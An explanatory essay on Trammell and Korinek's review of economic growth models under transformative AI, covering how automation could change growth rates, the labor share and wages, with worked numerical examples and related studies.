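# Trammell and Korinek on economic growth under transformative AI, and how far people would gain from it

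## The paper, its versions and the terms it uses

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews economic models in which machines can replace human labor. Economists had been building such models for years, using different notation and making different assumptions about what AI would change. Trammell and Korinek put the most influential ones into a common framework. They ask when AI would end the steady growth that industrial economies have had for two centuries, and what would then happen to wages and labor's share of income.

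In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor described two features of that steady growth, which economists now call the Kaldor facts. Output per person has risen at a roughly constant rate, about 2 percent a year in rich countries, which is enough to double it every 35 years. Wages have also made up a roughly constant fraction of output, called the labor share, of about two thirds. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other equipment that people produce and then use to produce other things.

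Kaldor had only American and British data, from the mid-19th to the mid-20th century. Later researchers found the same patterns in other industrial countries, and the patterns have held in the decades since. They look less like laws over a longer span. In the October 2023 version of the review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) plot world output per person since 1500, and its growth plainly speeds up. (The labor share in the distant past is hard to estimate and has no clear trend.) They use the plot to support the fairly weak claim that the growth rate has changed before, not to forecast. Anyone who expects AI to change it again still needs a mechanism, which the models are meant to supply.

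Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI, according to a University of Virginia profile by Meredith Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He is a professor of economics at the university and now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic lists him on its Economic Research team, on leave from Virginia. Trammell earned his doctorate at Oxford. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, lists him as one of its senior researchers and as a research scholar at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab.

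Korinek's employer, Anthropic, has an obvious stake in how people judge the economics of AI, so it matters where he did each piece of work. The September 2025 text of the review lists only academic affiliations for him and Trammell. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, builds on the review and came out as a working paper of Anthropic's institute.

### From a guide to a journal article

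The review began in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, with a subtitle that began "A guide to the vast range of possibilities". Trammell and Korinek (2020) wrote it for anyone comfortable with a moderate amount of mathematics, economist or not, and revised it as late as February 2023. In October 2023 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American body that circulates economists' drafts before peer review, issued a new version. Trammell and Korinek rewrote that version in September 2025, cutting the main text from about 55 pages to 27, and published the review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026 (volume 18, pages 589 to 611). A note on the title page of the 2025 revision directs readers from outside economics to the older text, which may still suit them better.

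The rewrite changed the abstract's content as well as its length. In the 2023 abstract, Trammell and Korinek start from the Kaldor facts and say that AI "may break one or both" of them. They go through models of AI in production, then models of AI in research, and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth and lower the labor share. They do not mention wages there.

The 2025 abstract opens with the possible "near arrival of systems that can automate essentially all work", and Trammell and Korinek go on to analyze the case of full automation. They are now firmer about production, writing that automating it fully would "robustly" raise the growth rate and lower the labor share, even if people still did all the research. They are more cautious about research. In 2023 they wrote that automating it would speed growth further, but in 2025 they add that it may not bring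 about the transformation by itself. They also now say outright that wages "may rise or fall". The 2025 abstract makes it clear that they examined whether workers end up richer and found that the answer depends on the assumptions, whereas someone who knew only the 2023 abstract could think the review didn't address the question.

### How the models describe production

The analysis is based on a production function, a formula for how much output given amounts of inputs produce. The simplest version has two inputs, capital (K) and labor (L), and treats everything the economy makes as a single good (Y). Trammell and Korinek assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both workers and machines doubles output.

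In a competitive market, the wage equals labor's marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker when the stock of machines stays the same. If an eleventh baker would let a bakery make 40 more loaves a day, the daily wage will be worth about 40 loaves. If the bakery offered less, a rival could profitably offer more, and if the wage were higher, the bakery would do better without the eleventh baker. The same reasoning applies to the rent on a machine. Under constant returns, wages and rents add up exactly to total output, so in the basic model no profit is left over, and whatever does not go to workers goes to the owners of capital.

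Total wages, or the wage bill, equal the labor share multiplied by output. The labor share and total wages can move in opposite directions, and much of the confusion about AI and wages comes from treating a falling share as a falling wage.

How the shares change depends on how easily capital can replace labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms use ε percent more capital per worker. When ε is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When ε is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one can drive growth.

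The 2020 guide gives everyday examples of both. Food and other goods substitute poorly for one another, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, and as factory goods became plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

For the algebra it is convenient to replace ε with the substitution parameter ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. This is negative for gross complements, positive for gross substitutes and exactly 1 for perfect substitutes, where a machine can simply take a worker's place at some fixed rate of exchange. The production function is then:

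Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. A stands for capital-augmenting technology (improvements that act like having more machines), and B for labor-augmenting technology (improvements that act like having more workers). AK and BL are "effective" capital and labor. When ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), in which the labor share stays at 1 − a however much capital there is.

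An example illustrates the role of ρ. Suppose a is one half and effective capital and effective labor both start at 1, so that output is 1 and the labor share is 50 percent. Effective capital then grows by a factor of 100 while effective labor stays the same.

| Elasticity (ε) | ρ | Output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | −1 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 10 | 50% |
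| 2 (gross substitutes) | 0.5 | 30 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | 1% |

With gross complements, a hundredfold increase in capital slightly less than doubles output, and nearly all the income goes to workers, who have become the scarce input. In the row with an elasticity of 2, output grows thirtyfold and the labor share falls to 9 percent. The wage bill still rises to about five and a half times its original level, because workers receive 9 percent of an output of 30, compared with half of an output of 1 before.

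### Why growth has depended on labor-augmenting technology

Economists' estimates put today's economy in the upper half of that table. Trammell and Korinek assume that capital and labor are at least weakly gross complements (ρ is zero or below), based on a 2022 review of the evidence by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues. Most of what they say about the industrial era follows from this assumption.

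People save part of what the economy produces and turn it into machines, so capital grows along with output, but the number of workers does not. If ρ is negative and nothing else changes, each new machine adds less than the last because the workforce is limited, and output per person levels off at a ceiling that B determines. Making machines more productive by raising A doesn't lift this ceiling, since it only adds to effective capital, which is already abundant. If ρ were positive, capital accumulation alone could sustain growth, but then the labor share would have fallen toward zero, and historically it has not.

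The way to keep output per person growing is to raise B. Suppose B rises by 2 percent a year, the workforce is constant and people save a constant fraction of output. If they save enough for capital to keep up, effective capital eventually grows at 2 percent a year, the same rate as effective labor. Under constant returns, output then grows at that rate too. The ratio of effective capital to effective labor stays constant, and so does the labor share. Hirofumi Uzawa derived this result in 1961, and it reproduces both Kaldor facts.

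Trammell and Korinek point to work by Daron Acemoglu from 2003 to explain why inventors would so reliably have come up with technology of this kind. When labor is the bottleneck, the most profitable inventions tend to be the ones that get more out of each worker, but this incentive disappears once labor is no longer the bottleneck.

A related effect is named after William Baumol, who studied industries such as live entertainment, where productivity hardly rises. If an economy needs several inputs that substitute poorly for one another, the slowest to improve eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows, and it takes a growing share of spending. The Baumol effect is the main reason very fast progress in one part of an economy can have a small effect on the total.

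The 2025 text defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. The definition does not refer to how clever the software is. AI that only made existing machines more productive would count as an increase in A, and with ρ below zero, an increase in A does little for long-run growth and pushes the labor share up. To be transformative, AI has to change ρ or do something equivalent. Artificial general intelligence is a different idea. Trammell and Korinek define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which leaves open whether anyone has built the robots that physical work would need.

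Transformative AI might lead to explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the double-exponential form, the rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In the hyperbolic form, the rate rises so quickly that the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek grant that basic physics rules out the hyperbolic form, and even eternal growth at a constant exponential rate. They claim that an economy could still follow such a path for a while, until it ran into a fixed factor, an input such as land or natural resources whose supply cannot grow.

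### What the authors leave out

Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how probable any of their scenarios is. The 2020 guide cites Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that AI would soon replace all human labor, as a reminder that such changes need not arrive on any particular schedule. In a footnote to the 2023 text, Trammell and Korinek refer readers who want a number to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of at least a tenfold rise in the growth rate at about 50 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives this century. In 2025, however, Trammell and Korinek do judge one outcome likely, though they give no date. They write that rapid growth with a plummeting labor share "will likely prevail at some point in the future".

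They also assume that markets clear, so that everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. In the 2023 text they call this innocuous for an economy like the United States over the past century, where unemployment has fluctuated around a low and fairly stable level. They add that it may not be if wages fall far. Many people would then stop working or be unable to find work, and a very low wage in the model might mean mass unemployment in practice.

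The basic models also don't distinguish one worker from another. Labor, L, is a single quantity with a single wage. That wage is best read as an average, which can rise while the pay of translators or truck drivers falls. Trammell and Korinek discuss differences in skill only briefly. They also focus mainly on where an economy ends up, and much less on what happens to people on the way there.

The most important omission for the question of who gains is the distribution of income. In the 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek say they do not survey how AI might change it, to keep the paper focused. The 2025 revision has a short passage on wage inequality and a paragraph in the conclusion on the concentration of capital, but its stated questions are still about growth, factor shares and wages. People can also live on dividends and government transfers. If nearly all income went to capital, how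 well most people lived would depend on who owned the capital and on what governments taxed and paid out, and the production function describes neither.

So the review does not show that AI will make everyone much richer. The nearest thing to that claim is in the 2020 guide, where Trammell and Korinek list the extremes that wages might reach: "very high in absolute terms but approximately zero percent of total output", close to zero, or high both in absolute terms and as a share of output. Which of these an economy gets depends on how closely machines substitute for people, how scarce natural resources become and what kind of technology inventors pursue.

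## What the models predict for output

In the simplest model of full automation, a machine can take any worker's place, so effective capital and effective labor just add up:

Y = AK + BL

A now measures how much new capital a unit of capital can produce in a year. Suppose a machine worth $100 produces $40 of goods a year, and people invest a quarter of output. Each machine then yields $10 of new machines a year. The new machines are as productive as the old ones because they need no workers. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, or by less if machines wear out quickly. Economists call this the AK model, and its long-run growth rate is sA, where s is the fraction of output that people save.

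This growth would continue even if nobody invented anything after the first robots. When capital and labor are gross complements, the long-run growth rate is the smaller of sA and g_B, where g_B is the growth rate of labor-augmenting technology. In the 2023 version of the review, Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate is the larger of the two when capital and labor are gross substitutes. If g_B is 2 percent and sA is 10 percent, a change from complements to substitutes raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent.

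Further inventions would raise A and make growth accelerate. If A rose by 2 percent a year, the growth rate in the example would climb from 10 to 20 percent within 35 years and keep rising, which is the double-exponential form of explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek find that, although people might save less as they got richer, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

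The robots might arrive even without rapid progress in AI. Imagine a robot that can do any job but costs far more than the workers it would replace. As ordinary equipment accumulates and technology improves, wages rise, while the robot's price stays the same. In a model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from earlier work, firms start building robots once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Here θ is the number of workers that a unit of capital replaces if firms build it as a robot, and α is the exponent on equipment in a Cobb-Douglas production function. If α is one third, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one person. This reasoning underlies Trammell and Korinek's judgment that rapid growth will probably come eventually. It requires only that such a robot is possible at some price, and that wages keep rising until building it is profitable.

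For growth to continue, machines have to be able to replicate themselves without much human help. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied an economy in which making robots takes labor. If adding one robot to the robot factory, given plenty of capital, leads to more than one additional robot, growth continues as in the AK model. Otherwise, the number of human workers limits how many robots the factory can make, and output levels off.

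### Tasks that still need people

Human work can hold back growth in other parts of the economy too. To study this, economists divide production into many tasks, of which machines can do a share b and only people can do the rest. The tasks matter equally and substitute poorly for one another, so ρ is below zero. If there is enough capital for machines to do everything they can, each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. Output is then:

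Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital grows without limit, the first term vanishes because ρ is negative. Output per worker approaches a ceiling of (1 − b)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) times what one worker could make without machines. With ρ = −1, an elasticity of 0.5, this multiple is (1 − b)^−2, which is 4 if machines can do half the tasks, 100 if they can do 90 percent and 10,000 if they can do 99 percent.

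At ρ = −1, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of all the tasks, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, all the workers move to the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor, so its amount rises from 1 to 10 and the reciprocal is one tenth. Machines supply the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, so their reciprocals are zero. The average reciprocal across all tasks is therefore one hundredth, and output is 100.

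The ceiling remains, however large b is, until machines can do the last task. After that, people and machines are perfect substitutes and the AK model applies. This argument applies the Baumol effect to AI. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which showed that an economy could keep growing at a steady rate, with a capital share well below 100 percent, even when automation was nearly complete.

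The ceilings are high, though, and an economy could grow very fast before reaching one. Growth then depends on how quickly b rises. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and capital keeps up, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year, which is roughly how fast rich countries have grown. For 20 percent growth, machines would have to take over nearly 9 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

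Task automation works like labor-augmenting technology in this model, because it lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Trammell and Korinek noted in 2023 that one could therefore see automation as the force behind the past two centuries of growth, with AI merely continuing the trend. They also describe a way for AI to break the trend before machines can do everything. If automation advances faster than capital accumulates, there are too few machines for all the tasks that machines could do, and people still do some of them. An extra machine can then replace a worker, and while this lasts the economy grows as if machines and workers were perfect substitutes.

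Many economists expect new human tasks to appear as machines take over old ones, as web development and data science did recently. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled this in 2018. Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened in the past, and they warn that extrapolating only from how fast machines are taking over today's tasks may greatly underestimate how far off full automation is. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that a machine with all of them could also do any task people came up with later.

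I find that reply convincing only for tasks where the result is all that matters.

 

Customers may also care who does the work, as in childcare, sport or religious services, and Trammell and Korinek themselves pass on Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand there. If other goods substitute poorly for such services, b never reaches 1. (What this would do to wages is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

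### Land and other fixed resources

Machines also need energy, materials and space. Trammell and Korinek refer to everything in fixed supply as land, W, and write output as:

Y = A F(K, L)^ᾱ W^(1 − ᾱ)

F combines capital and labor, ᾱ is the share of output that does not go to land, and A now raises the productivity of all the inputs at once. After full automation F consists almost entirely of machines, which accumulate along with output. Suppose ᾱ is 0.95 and A rises by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent, and in time so does capital, which adds another 0.95 percent to output. That leads to more capital and a further 0.9 percent, and so on. The steps add up to 20 percent, and the steady growth rate is:

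g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

Before automation, capital is the only input that accumulates in this way, and its share is about 33 percent. If g_A is 1 percent a year, raising the share of inputs that accumulate from 33 to 95 percent lifts growth from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year. Land prevents the growth rate from rising forever, but growth still settles far above historical rates. The formula doesn't show how long an economy would take to reach that rate.

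The 95 percent figure is based on the present economy, where natural resources earn less than 5 percent of output and their share is not rising appreciably. People also use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Predicted growth is very sensitive to land's share. It would be 10 percent a year with a land share of 10 percent, and 5 percent with a share of 20 percent. The Cobb-Douglas form also keeps land's share constant however many machines there are. If land is instead a gross complement, its share eventually rises toward 100 percent and growth stops, although Trammell and Korinek think such a hard constraint is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

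Robin Hanson found a larger jump in growth with a similar model in 2001, from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. Much of the difference comes from his assumption that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, in line with the historical progress of computer chips.

### Automating research

So far the pace of invention has been a given. In the standard model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, it depends on how many researchers there are and on how much they have already discovered:

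g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β matters most. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 1/3 for the whole economy, so research effort needs 3 percent annual growth to keep technology improving by 1 percent a year.

If machines do the research, a feedback loop appears. Better technology raises output, people invest part of it in more machines, and the machines do more research. With a Cobb-Douglas production function in which capital has the exponent α, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to 1/(1 − α) percent more capital. That speeds up research by λ/(1 − α) percent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it by β percent. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the gain exceeds the loss:

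λ/β > 1 − α

With today's α of about one third, the ratio has to exceed about 2/3. If capital and labor are strict gross complements in production, it has to exceed 1. The economy-wide estimate of 1/3 falls well short. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that this estimate is too low, because the average ability of researchers has declined as more people have gone into research, and AI developers could avoid this decline by copying their best model. Their corrected figure is about 3/5, still slightly below 2/3.

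Estimates for computing are much higher. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, which suggests a ratio of about 5. For software, the computation that many AI capabilities require has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than this efficiency, so the ratio is above 1. But these estimates are based on the assumption that each field's progress came only from its own work. If chip designers also benefited from advances in other industries, the true ratio for semiconductors is lower.

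Automating production as well as research lowers the threshold for λ/β. With a land share of 5 percent, α rises to 0.95, so λ/β needs to exceed only 0.05. Even the lowest estimate of λ/β is more than six times that. This explains why Trammell and Korinek are confident about automating production but cautious about automating research alone.

Automated research could still produce a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge might also bring forward the automation of production.

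Other limits on research would remain however many researchers there were. Some experiments, for instance, have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, but better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete because nobody has properly measured how quickly such tools improve.

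Research may also need information that comes only from making and using things, so even a million AI researchers as able as Einstein would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy. The third obstacle is that an inventor profits from a new process only until someone else finds a better one. If that happened almost at once, few firms would pay for the research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek later co-wrote with three other economists, models several research sectors that make one another more productive. Growth explodes if this technological feedback and the economic feedback from higher output to more research together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5 percent automation elsewhere,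 a singularity follows within six years. That period starts when software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast of when growth would take off. Trammell also writes that the models economists have used so far leave out the tools that let researchers work in parallel, and adding them could lengthen the delay.

### Whether it could happen soon

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect explosive growth in AI's capabilities but not in the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about how rich people would become rather than about growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

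They list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produced. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for the output. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the value intact, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively. The last condition looks too strict, at least in theory, because double-digit growth in the AK model needs full automation and enough saving, but no explosion in technology.

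Moll has also bet on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American real output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others took the opposite side, staking $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet is worth taking for them if they think the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

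*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers in favor of a slow acceleration. Jones and Tonetti use a task model with an elasticity below 1 and call the tasks that hold back output weak links. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have contributed little by comparison.

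Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

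These results depend on the assumed speed of automation, which is disputed. The 2.5 percent figure is based on the historical speed, and neither simulation covers an AI that learns to do all the remaining work within a few years. The historical estimates are also rough. In a step they call "heroic", Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in each year.

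The critics mostly dispute the timing, not the models. Moll and Imas say that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth and that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces a growth explosion once the last weak links are gone. The disagreement extends beyond timing only for goods that people want and machines can never fully produce. If those include personal services in which the human presence is part of the product, some weak links might be permanent.

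Growth is also hard to measure. The models treat output as a single good, but real economies keep adding new goods, and statisticians have to decide how to compare them with the old ones. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Trammell (2025) goes further in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* and writes that we can infer little from economic theory alone about how full automation would affect familiar variables such as GDP growth.

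## What the models predict for wages and the labor share

Wages can rise while the labor share falls, provided output grows fast enough to make up for it. In the production function introduced earlier, the wage is:

w = (1 − a) B^ρ L^(ρ − 1) Y^(1 − ρ)

If B, ρ and the workforce stay fixed, the wage grows in proportion to Y^(1 − ρ) and the labor share shrinks in proportion to Y^(−ρ). For any ρ between 0 and 1, rising output then means higher wages and a lower labor share. Suppose workers start with 60 percent of output, and machines accumulate until output is 100 times as large:

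| Elasticity (ε) | ρ | Wage relative to the start | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 times | 6% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.6 times | about 1% |
| Infinite | 1 | unchanged | 0.6% |

At 20 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 years. With an elasticity of 10, wages would rise by a little under 2 percent a year over that time, roughly the rate rich countries are used to. Workers would therefore notice no acceleration in their pay, despite the much faster economic growth.

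Wages rise in the first two rows because, under constant returns, all output goes to either workers or the owners of machines. The rent on a new machine equals what it adds to production, so if it also lowers the rent on existing machines, the lost rent goes to workers. Under perfect substitution, the rent doesn't fall however many machines are added, so wages don't rise.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once people have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other. Natives in the occupations where immigrants are relatively strongest may lose, but natives' total wages must rise.

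### When better robots take equipment from workers

Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that comparative advantage does not guarantee that workers are safe. People and machines will always be relatively better at different things, so both sides benefit from trading, but the terms of trade can get much worse for one of them. The combustion engine destroyed most of the economic value of horses, even though horses still have a comparative advantage over people at some things.

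A model with two sectors shows how wages can fall. In one sector, robots produce goods on their own. In the other, people work with equipment. If z is the fraction of capital that serves as workers' equipment, output is:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1 − α)

When robots become more efficient (A rises), capital invested in them earns more, so investors move capital out of the sector that employs people until the return there is equally high. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less. With α at one third, doubling robot efficiency cuts equipment per worker by about 65 percent and the wage by about 29 percent.

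Trammell and Korinek call such technology labor-depleting. Wages rise only if workers' own productivity improves fast enough to make up for the lost equipment:

g_B > [α/(1 − α)] g_A

With the same α, wages rise only if g_B is more than half of g_A. If labor-augmenting technology keeps improving by 2 percent a year, wages fall once robots improve by more than 4 percent a year. Adding more robots of a given quality leaves wages unchanged in this model, so the immigration analogy still holds in that case. Improvements in the robots push wages down because they raise the return that capital can earn without workers.

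The same thing happens in the model where firms start building robots because wages have risen. After that point, more capital no longer raises wages. General technological progress does, but wages fall if robots improve too much faster than everything else (more than three times as fast, when α is one third).

### Land and Hanson's model

Scarce land makes the outlook for wages worse, because machines and workers have to share it. As machines multiply, each unit of "capital plus labor" has less land to work with and adds less to output. If technological progress makes only capital more productive, wages grow in proportion to Y^(1 − ρ/ᾱ), where ᾱ is again the share of output that does not go to land. They rise only if

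ᾱ > ρ

With a land share of 5 percent, wages rise only if ρ is below 0.95, or equivalently if the elasticity of substitution is below 20. In the example of a hundredfold increase in output, wages rise about ninefold instead of tenfold at ρ = 0.5, and to 1.3 times their original level instead of 1.6 times at ρ = 0.9. Under perfect substitution, they fall by about a fifth. A land share of 20 percent would lower the limit on the elasticity to 5, and wages at ρ = 0.9 would then fall by more than 40 percent.

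An elasticity of 20 is far above the estimates for today's economy, which are at or below 1. But if robots could replace workers in any job at a fixed ratio, the elasticity would be infinite, so the condition fails in the case people usually mean by full automation.

Robin Hanson's 2001 model is an early example, and Trammell and Korinek explain a simplified version in their 2023 text. The model economy uses equipment, labor and land. Capital can serve as equipment or as robots that replace workers one for one, after adjusting for efficiency. At first robots are too expensive to build, and wages rise. Once they are worth building, growth jumps to 45 percent a year, by Hanson's estimate, and wages fall toward zero.

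The wage falls because workers can't charge more for their services than the same services would cost from a robot. In the long run a unit of capital earns a steady return, but it does the work of more and more people as technology improves. In the simplified version, the wage falls at the same rate that A rises. With Hanson's two-year doubling of A, the wage would halve every two years while output grew explosively.

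If the technology improves only equipment and not the robots, growth still rises, though by less, and wages stagnate instead of collapsing. But wages can still fall later. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar economy in 2019, except that land is a gross complement to the other inputs. Wages hold steady while land is plentiful, but eventually nearly all income goes to landowners and the wage falls to zero.

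### A constant labor share and the summary table

In theory, growth can be rapid without labor's share falling. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 (a Cobb-Douglas production function). Labor's share then stays constant, and wages grow along with consumption. If capital's exponent is one third and the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption and wages grow by 10 percent a year.

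Trammell and Korinek see a faint resemblance between this case and recent decades, when factories came to rely more on capital while demand for service workers stayed high. But they set the case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods. If the elasticity were higher, the labor share would fall toward zero, and if it were lower, consumption growth would depend on labor-augmenting technology, as it does now.

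In their 2025 text they summarize the long-run effects of automating production in a table, which in plain words comes to the following:

| Scenario | Output | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor are close but imperfect substitutes | Growth rate keeps rising | Falls to zero | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Capital and labor are perfect substitutes | Growth rate keeps rising | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
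| Machines build machines, but consumer goods are Cobb-Douglas | Growth rate keeps rising | No clear direction | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Close but imperfect substitutes, with scarce land | Permanently faster growth | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with scarce land | Permanently faster growth | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

The table assumes that inventors switch from improving workers to improving machines. If some labor-augmenting progress continued in the basic two-input model, wages would grow at the rate of that progress even under perfect substitution. Scarce land would again make wage growth harder. If technology raised the productivity of people and machines equally, wages would stagnate, because in the long run a worker would earn what a machine earns, and saving would hold that return roughly constant.

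### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages year by year as machines take over tasks in order of complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which makes an extra worker less valuable, while a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of capital accumulation, people earn only what a machine earns.

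If some tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, long-run wage growth is fastest, at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks annually. Faster automation slows wage growth, and if machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages fall to the cost of using machines for the same work and stay there.

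If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. In the scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last task. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. Output later grows by 18 percent a year in both scenarios. The parameters imply that wages fall from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 at the end, a drop of nearly two thirds.

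Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks to humans. Wages collapse, then recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labor scarce again. People living through the first few years of this scenario would have trouble telling it from the five-year path to full automation.

In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource receives 10 percent of output, and wages peak after about ten years even if machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In another, machines also automate research, and general technological progress can raise wages again after they collapse. They do not combine the two extensions, so their results don't show which effect on wages would be larger.

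Trammell and Korinek agree that automating more tasks should raise wages at first, but they warn that current data cannot determine what wages would be once people and machines become perfect substitutes. The data show only how much labor contributes to production today. Different combinations of labor's weight in the production formula and workers' productivity fit the data equally well but imply different wages under perfect substitution.

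With ρ = −1, for instance, doubling both labor's weight and workers' productivity leaves today's output unchanged, because the two changes cancel, but it quadruples the implied wage after full automation. That would be enough to turn Korinek and Suh's fall of nearly two thirds into a rise of about 40 percent. Their simulations are good evidence that wages can fall sharply under plausible assumptions, but they are a poor guide to where wages would settle.

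*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In his model, computers can do any work given enough computing power (compute), and the supply of compute grows without limit. The economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, meaning work without which growth would stall. From then on, a worker's pay is at most the value of the compute needed to do the same job. The labor share goes to zero because compute keeps growing and the human workforce does not.

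Yet total wages end up at least as high as before artificial general intelligence. Restrepo argues that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they had been earning in wages, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

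The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources too. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, but that helps workers only if they own some of the land.

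Restrepo's proof also starts from an economy with no compute, and his model has no separate stock of equipment. Today's workers use a great deal of equipment, and in the two-sector model they lose some of it to robots. In Korinek and Suh's model, the final wage of 0.5 is exactly what people would earn without machines. Wages can therefore satisfy a guarantee like Restrepo's and still end up far below today's.

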